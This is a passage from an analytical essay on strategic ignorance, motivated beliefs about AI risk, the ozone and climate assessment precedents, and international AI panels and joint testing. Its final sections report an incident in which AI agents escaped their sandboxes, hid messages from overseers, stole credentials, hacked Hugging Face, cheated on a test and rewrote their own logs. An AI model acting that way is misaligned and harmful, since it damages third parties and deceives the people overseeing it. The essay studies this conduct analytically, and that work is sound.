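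Ignorance doesn't always do harm. If both countries would have discovered that they had little to lose, uncertainty keeps one of them spending more than it would have chosen had it known, which partly offsets the general shortfall. Morath gives conditions under which a country's strategic ignorance always reduces joint welfare, but the formula used for A and B doesn't guarantee that those conditions hold.

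The model depends on findings becoming public. A government that could study its exposure in secret would benefit from knowing the result without alerting its neighbours, and might then understate it.

Morath's argument also concerns what a country learns about itself, since it assumes that everyone already agrees on how emissions affect the climate. For AI, the equivalent would be a study of how easily hackers could shut down a country's banks or power stations. The argument doesn't cover a study of whether AI systems deceive their developers, because the result would matter to everyone. Suppose that such a study either raised or lowered both countries' valuations in the same proportion, starting from 8 for A and 2 for B. A would still contribute, adjusting its effort to the result, and B's expected loss would be 0.25 with or without the study, so B would have no strategic reason to avoid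 it. Morath's argument therefore explains gaps in national preparedness better than it explains a refusal to fund basic research on AI safety.

No public evidence shows that any government has avoided studying its exposure to AI for this reason. A shortage of money or qualified people would also explain the gap in research.

### Liability for known dangers

Liability laws can make it profitable for even a single company not to know about a risk. Suppose a new AI agent has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a free test would reveal it. Repairing the flaw would delay the release, which would cost the company $200 million. Releasing the agent with the flaw would carry a 50% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. A court would make the company pay the full $1 billion if it had known about the flaw, but only $100 million if it hadn't.

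If the company doesn't test, it expects to pay 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $5 million, in damages. If it tests, it will repair any flaw it finds, because knowingly releasing a flawed agent would cost it an expected $500 million in damages. Testing therefore leads to an average of $20 million in repairs, so the company expects to save $15 million by not testing. Without testing, the public suffers an expected $50 million of harm and recovers $5 million of it.

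Reducing the penalty for known flaws to $100 million wouldn't help. The company would have no reason to avoid the test, but it would still release a flawed agent, because damages would average $50 million and the repair would cost $200 million. A better rule would treat the company as knowing what a reasonable test would have shown. Skipping the test would then cost it $50 million on average, so it would test and repair any flaw it found.

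Courts in many countries already hold manufacturers responsible for some dangers they should have discovered, and Arneson's idea of negligent ignorance leads to the same conclusion. But the standard for reasonable testing is far less settled for a new kind of AI system than for a car, so a developer may still expect to be better off without evidence of danger. Even a perfect liability rule would work only if the courts survived the accident.

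Outside evaluators remove much of the temptation to avoid learning about risks, because the company can't choose what they find. But a company that prefers not to know will also prefer not to let them in, or will limit what they can examine. Companies that have committed to embedded evaluators have given up some of this control, and the commitment's value depends on whether the evaluators can write down what they see.

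### Who gains from a low estimate of AI risk

Shareholders gain from a low estimate of AI risk, and so do employees with shares, officials who promise growth or victory over a rival country, and customers who like the products. Most of them also lose very little by holding a mistaken belief, because one person's belief hardly affects the outcome. The economist Bryan Caplan made the same point about voters. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses almost nothing by holding a comfortable but mistaken belief.

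Suppose an engineer would resign if she put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and that resigning would mean giving up $2 million in shares. Her departure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million. If she values her own survival at $50 million, a mistakenly low estimate costs her an expected $50 and saves her $2 million. If a catastrophe would cost everyone a total of $100 trillion, her mistake costs them an expected $100 million. Accuracy about a shared danger is itself a public good, and people who consider only their own interests will put too little effort into it.

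An executive who can delay a release has far more influence. If her decision changed the risk by 1%, the same error would cost her $500,000, which may still be much less than her stake in the company. Someone who cares about other people's losses has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may also find a high estimate more distressing.

None of this shows that AI developers or officials hold motivated beliefs, and there is very little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026. No published study appears to have tested whether AI lab employees' estimates of catastrophic risk vary with their shareholdings or change after they leave. There is even less evidence about officials, because Sacks's posts and President Trump's remarks contain no estimates to examine.

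Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda and Marcus Williams all work for companies that would profit from reassurance about AI risk, yet they gave risk estimates of 10% or more, so denial is not uniform among staff. But a few worried employees are weak evidence of what the colleagues who build and sell the products believe.

Evidence on strategic ignorance is also mixed. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic admitted to investors that its measurements of alignment may get worse. Companies determined not to know would have done neither. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack when OpenAI began looking into it, so ignorance was no longer much of a defence. Outsiders also can't see which tests a company considered but didn't run.

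### Motives on the worried side

People who fear AI also have interests that favor their belief. A safety researcher's salary, grants and standing depend on others taking the danger seriously, and believing that one is helping to save humanity can be deeply satisfying. People may also convince themselves that a danger is greater than it is so that they prepare for it. Bénabou and Tirole call this "defensive pessimism", as when a successful student persuades himself that the next exam will be much harder. Bénabou notes that his model could work in the opposite direction among people who dislike disappointment more than they enjoy hope, although he thinks this is less common.

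More money is behind low estimates of the risk than high ones, but that doesn't show which side is more biased, since status among friends and colleagues can matter as much as money. A researcher whose whole circle expects a catastrophe may find it as hard to lower her estimate as an executive would to raise his.

A motive for holding a belief affects how much other people should learn from it, but does not make the belief false. An estate agent would call most houses sound, and many of them are. If an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe and asks an expert, the expert's motive affects how much the observer should learn from the answer.

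| | Says "safe" if it is safe | Says "safe" if it is dangerous | Chance that it is safe if the expert says "safe" | Chance that it is dangerous if the expert says "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Expert with an interest in "safe" | 95% | 75% | 56% | 83% |

Reassurance from an expert who stands to gain from it is weak evidence, but a warning from the same expert is slightly stronger evidence than a warning from an independent one. High risk estimates from laboratory employees therefore deserve notice, and so does a safety researcher's statement that a feared danger has turned out to be small. Neither can replace examining the arguments.

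The charge of motivated belief is also easy to abuse. If a critic treats a sceptic's denial of the charge as further proof of it, nothing the sceptic says can count against it. A fair accusation has to include a prediction that an observer could find to be false.

### Observations that would tell the difference

Paying people for accurate estimates is better at exposing lies than motivated beliefs. A strategic optimist, who privately expects trouble, would give a higher risk estimate if the answer were confidential and the reward large enough. Babcock's students kept much of their bias despite a reward for accuracy. So an executive whose estimate doesn't change when she is paid for accuracy is probably sincere, but her belief may still be motivated.

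The table sets out what several tests should show if each explanation were the whole story.

| Test | Lie | Honest mistake | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accurate private forecasts | The forecast moves to the estimate the person really holds | Any change is as likely to go against the person's interest as with it | The forecast moves only part of the way, or not at all |
| Change what the person stands to gain | The public statement changes but the private forecast doesn't | Neither changes | The private forecast changes too |
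| Give good and bad news of equal strength | Private forecasts respond equally to both | Forecasts respond equally to both | Forecasts respond more to the good news |
| Offer free information | The person takes it privately | The person takes it | The person sometimes declines it |

The most telling test of whether interest shapes a belief is to change what the person stands to gain. Researchers could ask employees for confidential forecasts before and after they sold their shares or moved to another employer. They would need to interpret the results carefully, since an employee might leave because she had already changed her mind.

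Nobody can pay a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, so paid forecasts would have to concern events that people will live to check, such as whether a model will break out of its test environment within six months or how often it will misreport its own actions. A forecaster could be accurate about these events and still be biased about extinction risk, but one whose errors always favoured early release would deserve less trust about that risk.

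A laboratory could run the cleanest version of this experiment itself. Before a release, it would randomly assign reviewers to argue for or against releasing, give them all the same test results, and pay them for accurate forecasts of the first six months after release. Because the roles were random, any consistent gap between the two groups' forecasts would come from the side each had argued. The laboratory could then ask both groups to list the weaknesses in their own case and see whether the gap closed.

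## Whether scientific assessment brought states together on ozone and climate

Governments can appoint an assessment body, a panel that reviews the evidence on a risk and reports to all of them. If differing beliefs about the risk stop some states from contributing, a source that every state trusts should help bring those beliefs closer together. The usual example of success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which the world gave up most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. According to *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), policymakers "listened to science and acted". Governments have had a scientific panel on climate change since 1988 but have achieved much less.

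### From suspicion to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how American consumers and regulators ended the use of CFCs in most spray cans within a few years, while European governments rejected that approach.

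The danger then seemed to recede. Maureen Christie recounts that scientists took the warning very seriously at first, but measured ozone levels did not clearly show the effect. A National Academy of Sciences report had predicted an ozone loss of 16%, but the academy's 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the estimate to 2–4%. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes. It stopped funding this research partly because of the lower estimate and partly because customers would not buy more expensive substitutes while they could still get CFCs.

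In March 1985, 28 countries met in Vienna, agreed to share information on CFCs, and authorised the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to start talks on controls, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes. The Vienna Convention did not require anyone to cut production, so even a government that doubted that CFCs damage the ozone layer could sign it while giving up almost nothing.

Two months later, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% below its 1960s level. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the scientists had hesitated to publish so strange a result. Satellites had missed the "ozone hole" because their computers rejected any reading far below what existing models predicted.

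Benedick also says that the British government, which opposed controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team for political reasons, and that American chemical companies funded it instead. If he is right, this is a case of strategic ignorance by a government, but he negotiated against Britain, so his account may be biased.

Scientists did not yet know whether CFCs or natural causes had produced the ozone hole, but it immediately alarmed the public and politicians. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September an industry alliance that DuPont had helped found endorsed international limits, and DuPont then did the same.

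DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs had earned it little since the late 1970s, and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price. Few companies could make the substitutes, but there would be no market for them unless governments restricted CFCs. Steed also expected strict American rules unless industry acted. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, a campaign group's account of its own lawsuit, argues that the threat of such rules made the American government want a treaty, so that American companies would not be the only ones bound. Beliefs, costs and the outlook for substitutes all changed within about a year, and the record does not show which of them was decisive.

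When formal negotiations began in late 1986, the evidence was still thin. Benedick told the Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss outside the polar regions. At existing emission levels, the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years. The European Community, the main opponent of controls, relied heavily on data from a few chemical companies. The American team once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

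Governments accepted a costly treaty to protect the ozone layer before they agreed on what caused the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013). They promised to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. On the same day, a NASA aircraft flew into the ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide, a product of the suspected reaction, at about 500 times its normal level (C&EN 1988). Scientists announced their first results two weeks later.

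### How governments tightened the treaty

The clearest case of new evidence preceding a change in position came in March 1988. The Ozone Trends Panel, formed by NASA and other agencies in October 1986, had more than 100 scientists re-examine the ground and satellite records. It found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. DuPont's chairman had just refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone dispute, dates the company's reversal to three weeks after that refusal.

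A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that money was irrelevant, because the company had been moving towards substitutes for two years and knew that the findings would bring stricter rules. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that the panel's report did not call for any particular policy and that DuPont could have insisted that the Montreal limits were enough, as most companies that used CFCs did. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that management had stayed consistent, so a change of leadership doesn't explain the reversal. The panel's findings best explain why DuPont acted that month, and the company's work on substitutes explains why it was able to.

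In Europe, companies' decisions and government policy changed together. In December 1988 the German producer Hoechst, which earned only 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs, accepted an eventual phase-out, and it later brought its target forward to 1995. The German government then pressed its neighbours, and the European Community adopted a phase-out by 2000. President George H. W. Bush made the same promise a day later, "provided that safe substitutes are available".

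An assessment by UNEP (1989) reported that chlorine and bromine compounds, largely man-made, were primarily responsible for the ozone hole. By then the main producers had already committed to an eventual phase-out. In London in June 1990, governments agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000. They also created a fund for developing countries, which objected mainly to having to pay for a problem they had not caused.

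Experts had thought CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, would be especially hard to replace, but electronics companies found other ways to clean the boards or stopped needing to clean them. World consumption fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigerator makers, who had similar legal duties but relied on chemical companies for a replacement, moved much more slowly.

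### Rival explanations of Montreal

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas gives most credit to an "epistemic community", a network of scientists and officials with shared knowledge and aims. They gathered evidence, passed it to governments and companies, and helped write the policies. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members he identified, including Molina, Rowland and Benedick, so Benedick's testimony that science was indispensable is a participant's view. The network helps explain why American officials acted on an unproven theory. It explains less about Britain, which resisted controls even though Joseph Farman, who helped discover the hole, was on Haas's list.

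Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in 1994 that a state's position depends on how vulnerable it is to the damage and how much prevention would cost it. Vulnerable states with low costs push for a treaty, and less vulnerable states with high costs resist. This fits Britain and France, whose chemical industries would have borne the cost. Germany's vulnerability hardly changed between 1987 and 1989, but the expected cost of giving up CFCs fell. A state's view of its vulnerability depends on whether it believes that CFCs destroy ozone, so interests and beliefs are not fully separate explanations.

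Edward Parson argues in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter of his history of the Montreal Protocol, that technical assessment of substitutes was central. After the protocol was agreed, governments set up panels in which engineers from industry judged how quickly each use of CFCs could end. The engineers also helped one another solve the remaining problems, so the assessment lowered the cost of ending CFC use. The experience with CFC-113 supports Parson's view. But companies strongly influenced which substitutes seemed feasible, and some of the chemicals they chose also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did.

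Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, attributed the outcome to national costs and benefits. In 2007 he compared the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required rich countries to limit greenhouse gases, using existing estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. The last column of the table divides cost by benefit to show how likely an American official would have to think the ozone theory was for the cuts to be worth making.

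| Choice for the United States | Benefit | Cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 0.6% |
| The same CFC cuts, made alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | 1.5% |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | Not worth it at any probability |

On these figures, the cuts were so cheap that even an official who gave the ozone theory a 2% chance of being right should have signed, so differences in belief hardly mattered. For Kyoto, the benefit would have had to be 27 times larger to cover the cost, so a somewhat more alarming assessment would have changed nothing. The Kyoto figures are open to challenge because they count only benefits to the United States and treat a first step as if it were the whole policy.

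Scott Barrett gives a similar explanation and adds that the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made free-riding less attractive.

### How the climate panel produces agreed text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grew partly out of the ozone experience. In 1987 Benedick proposed replacing a small group of largely self-selected scientists with a formal body, whose findings he thought governments would respect more. Some Reagan officials who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, and environmental groups feared that it would. The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP founded the panel in 1988.

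IPCC scientists review published research and write long chapters almost without government involvement. They then draft a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from member governments must approve each sentence by consensus, while the scientists check that the wording still matches the chapters. A government that has approved the text cannot easily claim later that foreigners imposed it.

The procedure also gives every government a chance to bargain over the facts. Bayer and Crippa (2025) studied governments' written comments on a draft summary and argue that national interests shape governments' efforts to influence it (*Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*). Some activists think the result is too timid (Inside Climate News, *Do Leaked Climate Reports Help or Hurt Public Understanding of Global Warming?*). In 2024, governments also twice failed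 to agree on a timetable that would have the panel's next reports ready for a review of progress under the climate treaties (Changemakr Asia, *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk as countries clash*).

The agreed text has nevertheless become much firmer. In 1995 governments accepted that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. They rated the human role in recent warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 they accepted that human influence was "unequivocal". Oil exporters joined this consensus, so the assessments did narrow the gap between governments' publicly stated estimates.

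However, approving a report's wording does not limit what a government can say later. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. After its publication, President Trump accused climate scientists of having a political agenda. That December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was a "con job". On 7 January 2026 he ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and from the 1992 UN climate convention, on which the later treaties depend. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice. On 27 January the country left the 2015 Paris Agreement for the second time, having first left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. The scientific evidence grew stronger throughout these years, so elections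 explain the reversals.

### Why pledges fell short of the agreed science

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but each government decides its own pledge. In November 2025 UNEP projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century even if governments kept all their pledges, and 2.8°C under existing policies.

Free-riding can explain the shortfall even if every government believes the science. In a standard version of the model in *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022), ten identical countries that act separately each do a tenth of what would be best for all. If an assessment convinces them that the damage will be twice as great as they thought, each doubles its effort, but the best level doubles too. The number of countries willing to stay in a treaty does not change, so there are as many free-riders as before.

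The costs of addressing ozone loss and climate change also differ. Maxwell and Briscoe noted in 1997 that a few chemical companies stood to gain from the ozone treaty, while its costs were spread thinly across CFC users. They expected the costs of climate policy to be concentrated. Oil companies had less to gain from substitutes than DuPont did, and some resisted climate policy even though their own scientists had predicted the warming, as Exxon's had. Melnick argues that publishing a country's plans can also hurt its leaders politically at home.

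### When learning hurts cooperation

Some economists have asked whether shared evidence can make agreement harder. Suppose two countries consider a joint programme that costs 11. They know that it is worth 10 to one of them and 2 to the other, but not which country is which. Each expects a benefit of 6 and is willing to pay half the cost, 5.5. If a study then identifies the country in greater danger, the safer one would lose 3.5 by paying its half, so it withdraws. The endangered country won't pay 11 alone for something worth 10 to it, so the programme fails even though it is worth 12 to the two countries together.

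Na and Shin found an effect of this kind in 1998, in a model of three countries negotiating before and after they learned how much each stood to lose. In their review, Vosooghi and Caparrós report that learning does not always hurt in more general models by Kolstad (2007) and by Finus and Pintassilgo (2013).

In the example, learning which country is more endangered does damage only because the two split the cost equally. If the endangered country pays 9.5 and the safer one 1.5, both still gain 0.5. Learning can also help when countries are unsure how bad the danger is for everyone. Suppose the programme costs 14 and is equally likely to be worth 3 to each country or 9 to each. Without a study, each expects a value of 6 and refuses to pay 7. If a study shows that the value is 9, both join and each gains 2. An assessment of the overall danger may therefore do more for a treaty than one that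 shows which countries will suffer least, unless the countries can also renegotiate who pays.

### When a panel would withhold findings

Sceptics sometimes suspect scientific panels of hiding reassuring evidence. Vosooghi and Caparrós ask when this would make sense for a panel that can't lie but can stay silent. In their model, the panel wants countries to cut emissions by the amount that is best for all of them, but countries always cut less. A finding that the damage is lower than people think would make them cut even less.

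Suppose the damage lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so that governments start by expecting 0.5. If θ is the probability that the panel has learned the true value, it stays silent about any value below:

1 − 1/θ + √(1 − θ)/θ

| Chance that the panel knows the answer | It withholds findings below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.09 |
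| 100% | Nothing |

A panel with a 75% chance of knowing the value may be silent because it doesn't know, or because it has found a value below 0.33, and each has a 25% chance. Governments that hear nothing therefore average 0.5, their estimate if the panel doesn't know, with 0.17, the middle of the range below 0.33, and assume 0.33. A panel that has found 0.4 publishes it, even though governments will do less than they would have at 0.5, because silence would lower their estimate to 0.33, while a panel that has found 0.2 stays silent. If governments are sure that the panel knows, they treat any silence as a sign that it found a low value, so it has to reveal whatever it finds.

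The suspicion is therefore reasonable only when the panel is poorly informed and the danger is clearly smaller than governments believe. Vosooghi and Caparrós think this is unlikely for climate change and recommend more research, which would make it harder for the panel to justify silence. In practice the IPCC reviews published work, so a sceptical government can look for omissions itself. The model also assumes that all countries begin with the same estimate and judge the panel in the same way, so it doesn't cover a government that distrusts the panel from the start.

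Exaggeration is risky too. *Information manipulation and climate agreements* finds that overstating the damage can draw more countries into a treaty once the overstatement has been made, but that the expected effect beforehand is ambiguous. Benedick ordered his team never to exaggerate the case against CFCs, because he did not want opponents to use exaggerations against it. Colo (2018) is more hopeful about honest advice under uncertainty and concludes that the IPCC can help countries reach a more efficient outcome.

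### A danger without a measured trend

Nobody can measure the risk of AI catastrophe as the Ozone Trends Panel measured ozone loss, in percentages. An agent that escapes its test environment reveals a fault, but nobody can convert that fault into a fraction of safety lost since last year. Governments can act without such a number, as they did when they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before anyone had established ozone loss outside Antarctica. But they did have a known chemical mechanism and a hole that returned every spring, which scientists could fly into to test rival causes. The attack on Hugging Face, like the ozone hole, shocked people before they agreed on what it meant, but no single measurement could settle whether it was a step towards catastrophe.

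The absence of a trend is weak evidence of safety. Chlorine over Antarctica tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, but ozone collapsed once chlorine passed two parts per billion. An AI assessment body would also need to examine results that its models treat as errors, which the satellite computers did not do.

Neither case shows that a shared estimate is enough to make states contribute, but ozone gives better evidence that a panel can help by assessing what precautions cost. A secure test environment might be cheap enough that governments with risk estimates of 1% and 20% would both require it. A long halt to development is closer to Kyoto, because it would cost much more and nobody has a substitute for the most capable AI systems.

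DuPont's gains are also relevant to David Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wants rules that would favour it. DuPont expected to profit from restrictions on CFCs, but the theory behind the restrictions was still correct. Congress dealt with the profits separately in 1990 by taxing the windfall that CFC producers made as supplies ran short.

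## What AI scientific panels and joint testing have achieved

Two international panels already review the evidence on AI for governments, and institutes and companies also test AI systems together. This work could narrow the belief gap in three visible ways:

- Governments or companies could agree on a text that describes the danger.
- They could change their official positions, for example by supporting a rule they had opposed.
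- They could contribute more, by paying for tests, reporting accidents or delaying a product.

An agreed text is the weakest sign of progress, because writers can reach agreement by being vague or by recording that experts disagree. Official positions are more informative, although a new government can reverse them. Larger contributions to safety reduce the danger directly, but an actor may make them for commercial reasons without changing its estimate of the risk.

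### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 independent experts write it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. Research institutes, campaign groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have commented on drafts.

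The experts have the final say on the wording, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The experts therefore avoid bargaining over sentences, but a government can nominate an adviser without accepting any of the findings.

The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts in its text. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of human control over AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A government that puts the risk at 1% and one that puts it at 20% could both cite that passage. It gives them a common description of the dispute but doesn't narrow the gap between them.

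The clearest change in an official position was a move away from international agreement. The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. Politics is a better explanation than any new doubt about the science, because a new president had taken office just before the first edition came out and his government was hostile to international oversight of AI.

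The report has done better at spotting dangers early. In February 2026 Bengio discussed the new edition with Singapore's digital minister and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute. Asked what had changed in a year, he pointed to AI agents that work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another with less human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). OpenAI's agents did all of this within five months. Bengio's warning was accurate, but OpenAI's precautions at the time don't suggest that the company had acted on it.

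### The UN panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers only non-military AI. According to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policies. The UN cannot review or veto its findings.

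In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer notes that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

The debate was about who should assess AI and hardly touched on how dangerous it is. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the American delegate's objection that the panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Britain asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle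 disagreements. A government's vote for or against the panel is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous that government thinks AI is.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also said that policymakers need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Ressa called the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high" (Global Issues' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026)).

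Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the report expressed the effects of AI on inequality "in a shared scientific language for the first time" and made them impossible to set aside (United Nations). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). These statements express hopes, since governments can still set a report aside. The American government had opposed the panel before it had written anything.

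### Joint tests

Panels review existing evidence, and joint tests produce new evidence. The main exercises so far differ in what they tested and how much outsiders can see.

| Who took part | What they examined | What they found | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of government AI institutes, three exercises in 2024 and 2025 | Models from Meta, Google and Mistral in several languages, then AI agents | Small differences in method affected the scores, and safeguards varied between languages | Relatively little, since the aim was to compare methods |
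| American and British institutes with OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT's agent and OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Two flaws that together let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time | Details of most of the weaknesses in the biological safeguards |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each other's publicly available models | Each company's models did better on some tests and worse on others | Each company's model weights and training data |
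| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, since 2025 | Weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities that members report to one another | Members don't publish the reports they exchange | Nearly everything |

OpenAI said it fixed the flaws in ChatGPT's agent within one working day. The test clearly changed what the company did, but any company would want to stop strangers from hijacking its customers' sessions, whatever it believed about the risk of extinction from AI.

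The international network of AI institutes shows that governments can test AI together without agreeing on how dangerous it is. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suited governments that no longer wanted to emphasise safety, and the members kept working together. Their joint tests have mostly helped them compare methods, so the results have not yet given a sceptical government much reason to change its estimate of the risk.

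The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is relevant to the saviour premium because each company could compare its own models with its rival's. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but worse at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their rules. Neither company could reasonably conclude from these results that it was the more careful of the two. However, the tests covered models already on sale, and the saviour premium concerns systems that neither company has built yet.

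The pledges of September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators would allow much deeper access, but a company can still limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did by redacting parts of METR's earlier report. OpenAI's decision to let in METR and Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether shared evidence changes what companies and governments do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

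OpenAI trains and tests its models inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In May and June 2026 it was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. Many of their sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could fetch software from an internal server called Artifactory.

On 12 May an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent found a way to make the server contact the internet on its behalf. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board where they shared ways to escape their restrictions (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the server.

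One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this activity in late May. But when the agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July, the people handling the response did not know about the message board or realise what it meant. They closed one security hole, rebuilt the server and resumed testing. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, but by 8 July agents had recreated it by hiding messages in folder names. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

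The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. On 10 July an agent collected 14 Hugging Face passwords and access keys that users had left exposed online. The next day agents exploited two previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

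Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, by which time agents had also taken control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

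OpenAI said the agents behaved as they did because they cheated to earn rewards, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. During the attack, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", also found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

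### What the outside investigators added

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

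The investigators also corrected the public account of why the agents attacked. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents had developed a cheat that worked on any task within four hours (Greenblatt (2026)), but expected the automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. The agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

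OpenAI later established that its version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the effort could not have raised any scores. The investigators' account is more worrying than the first one because it describes an agent hiding evidence from its supervisors by rewriting its logs, not just cheating on a test by looking up answers.

The inquiry had clear limits. OpenAI chose the period in scope, 7 to 13 July, so the investigators concentrated on the attack and said much less about the warnings of late May. Three people each working ten hours a day for six days would have had about nine seconds per message, so they presumably relied on searches, samples or automated help. OpenAI also left the exact instructions it had given the agents out of its own report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

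### How the UN panel read the incident

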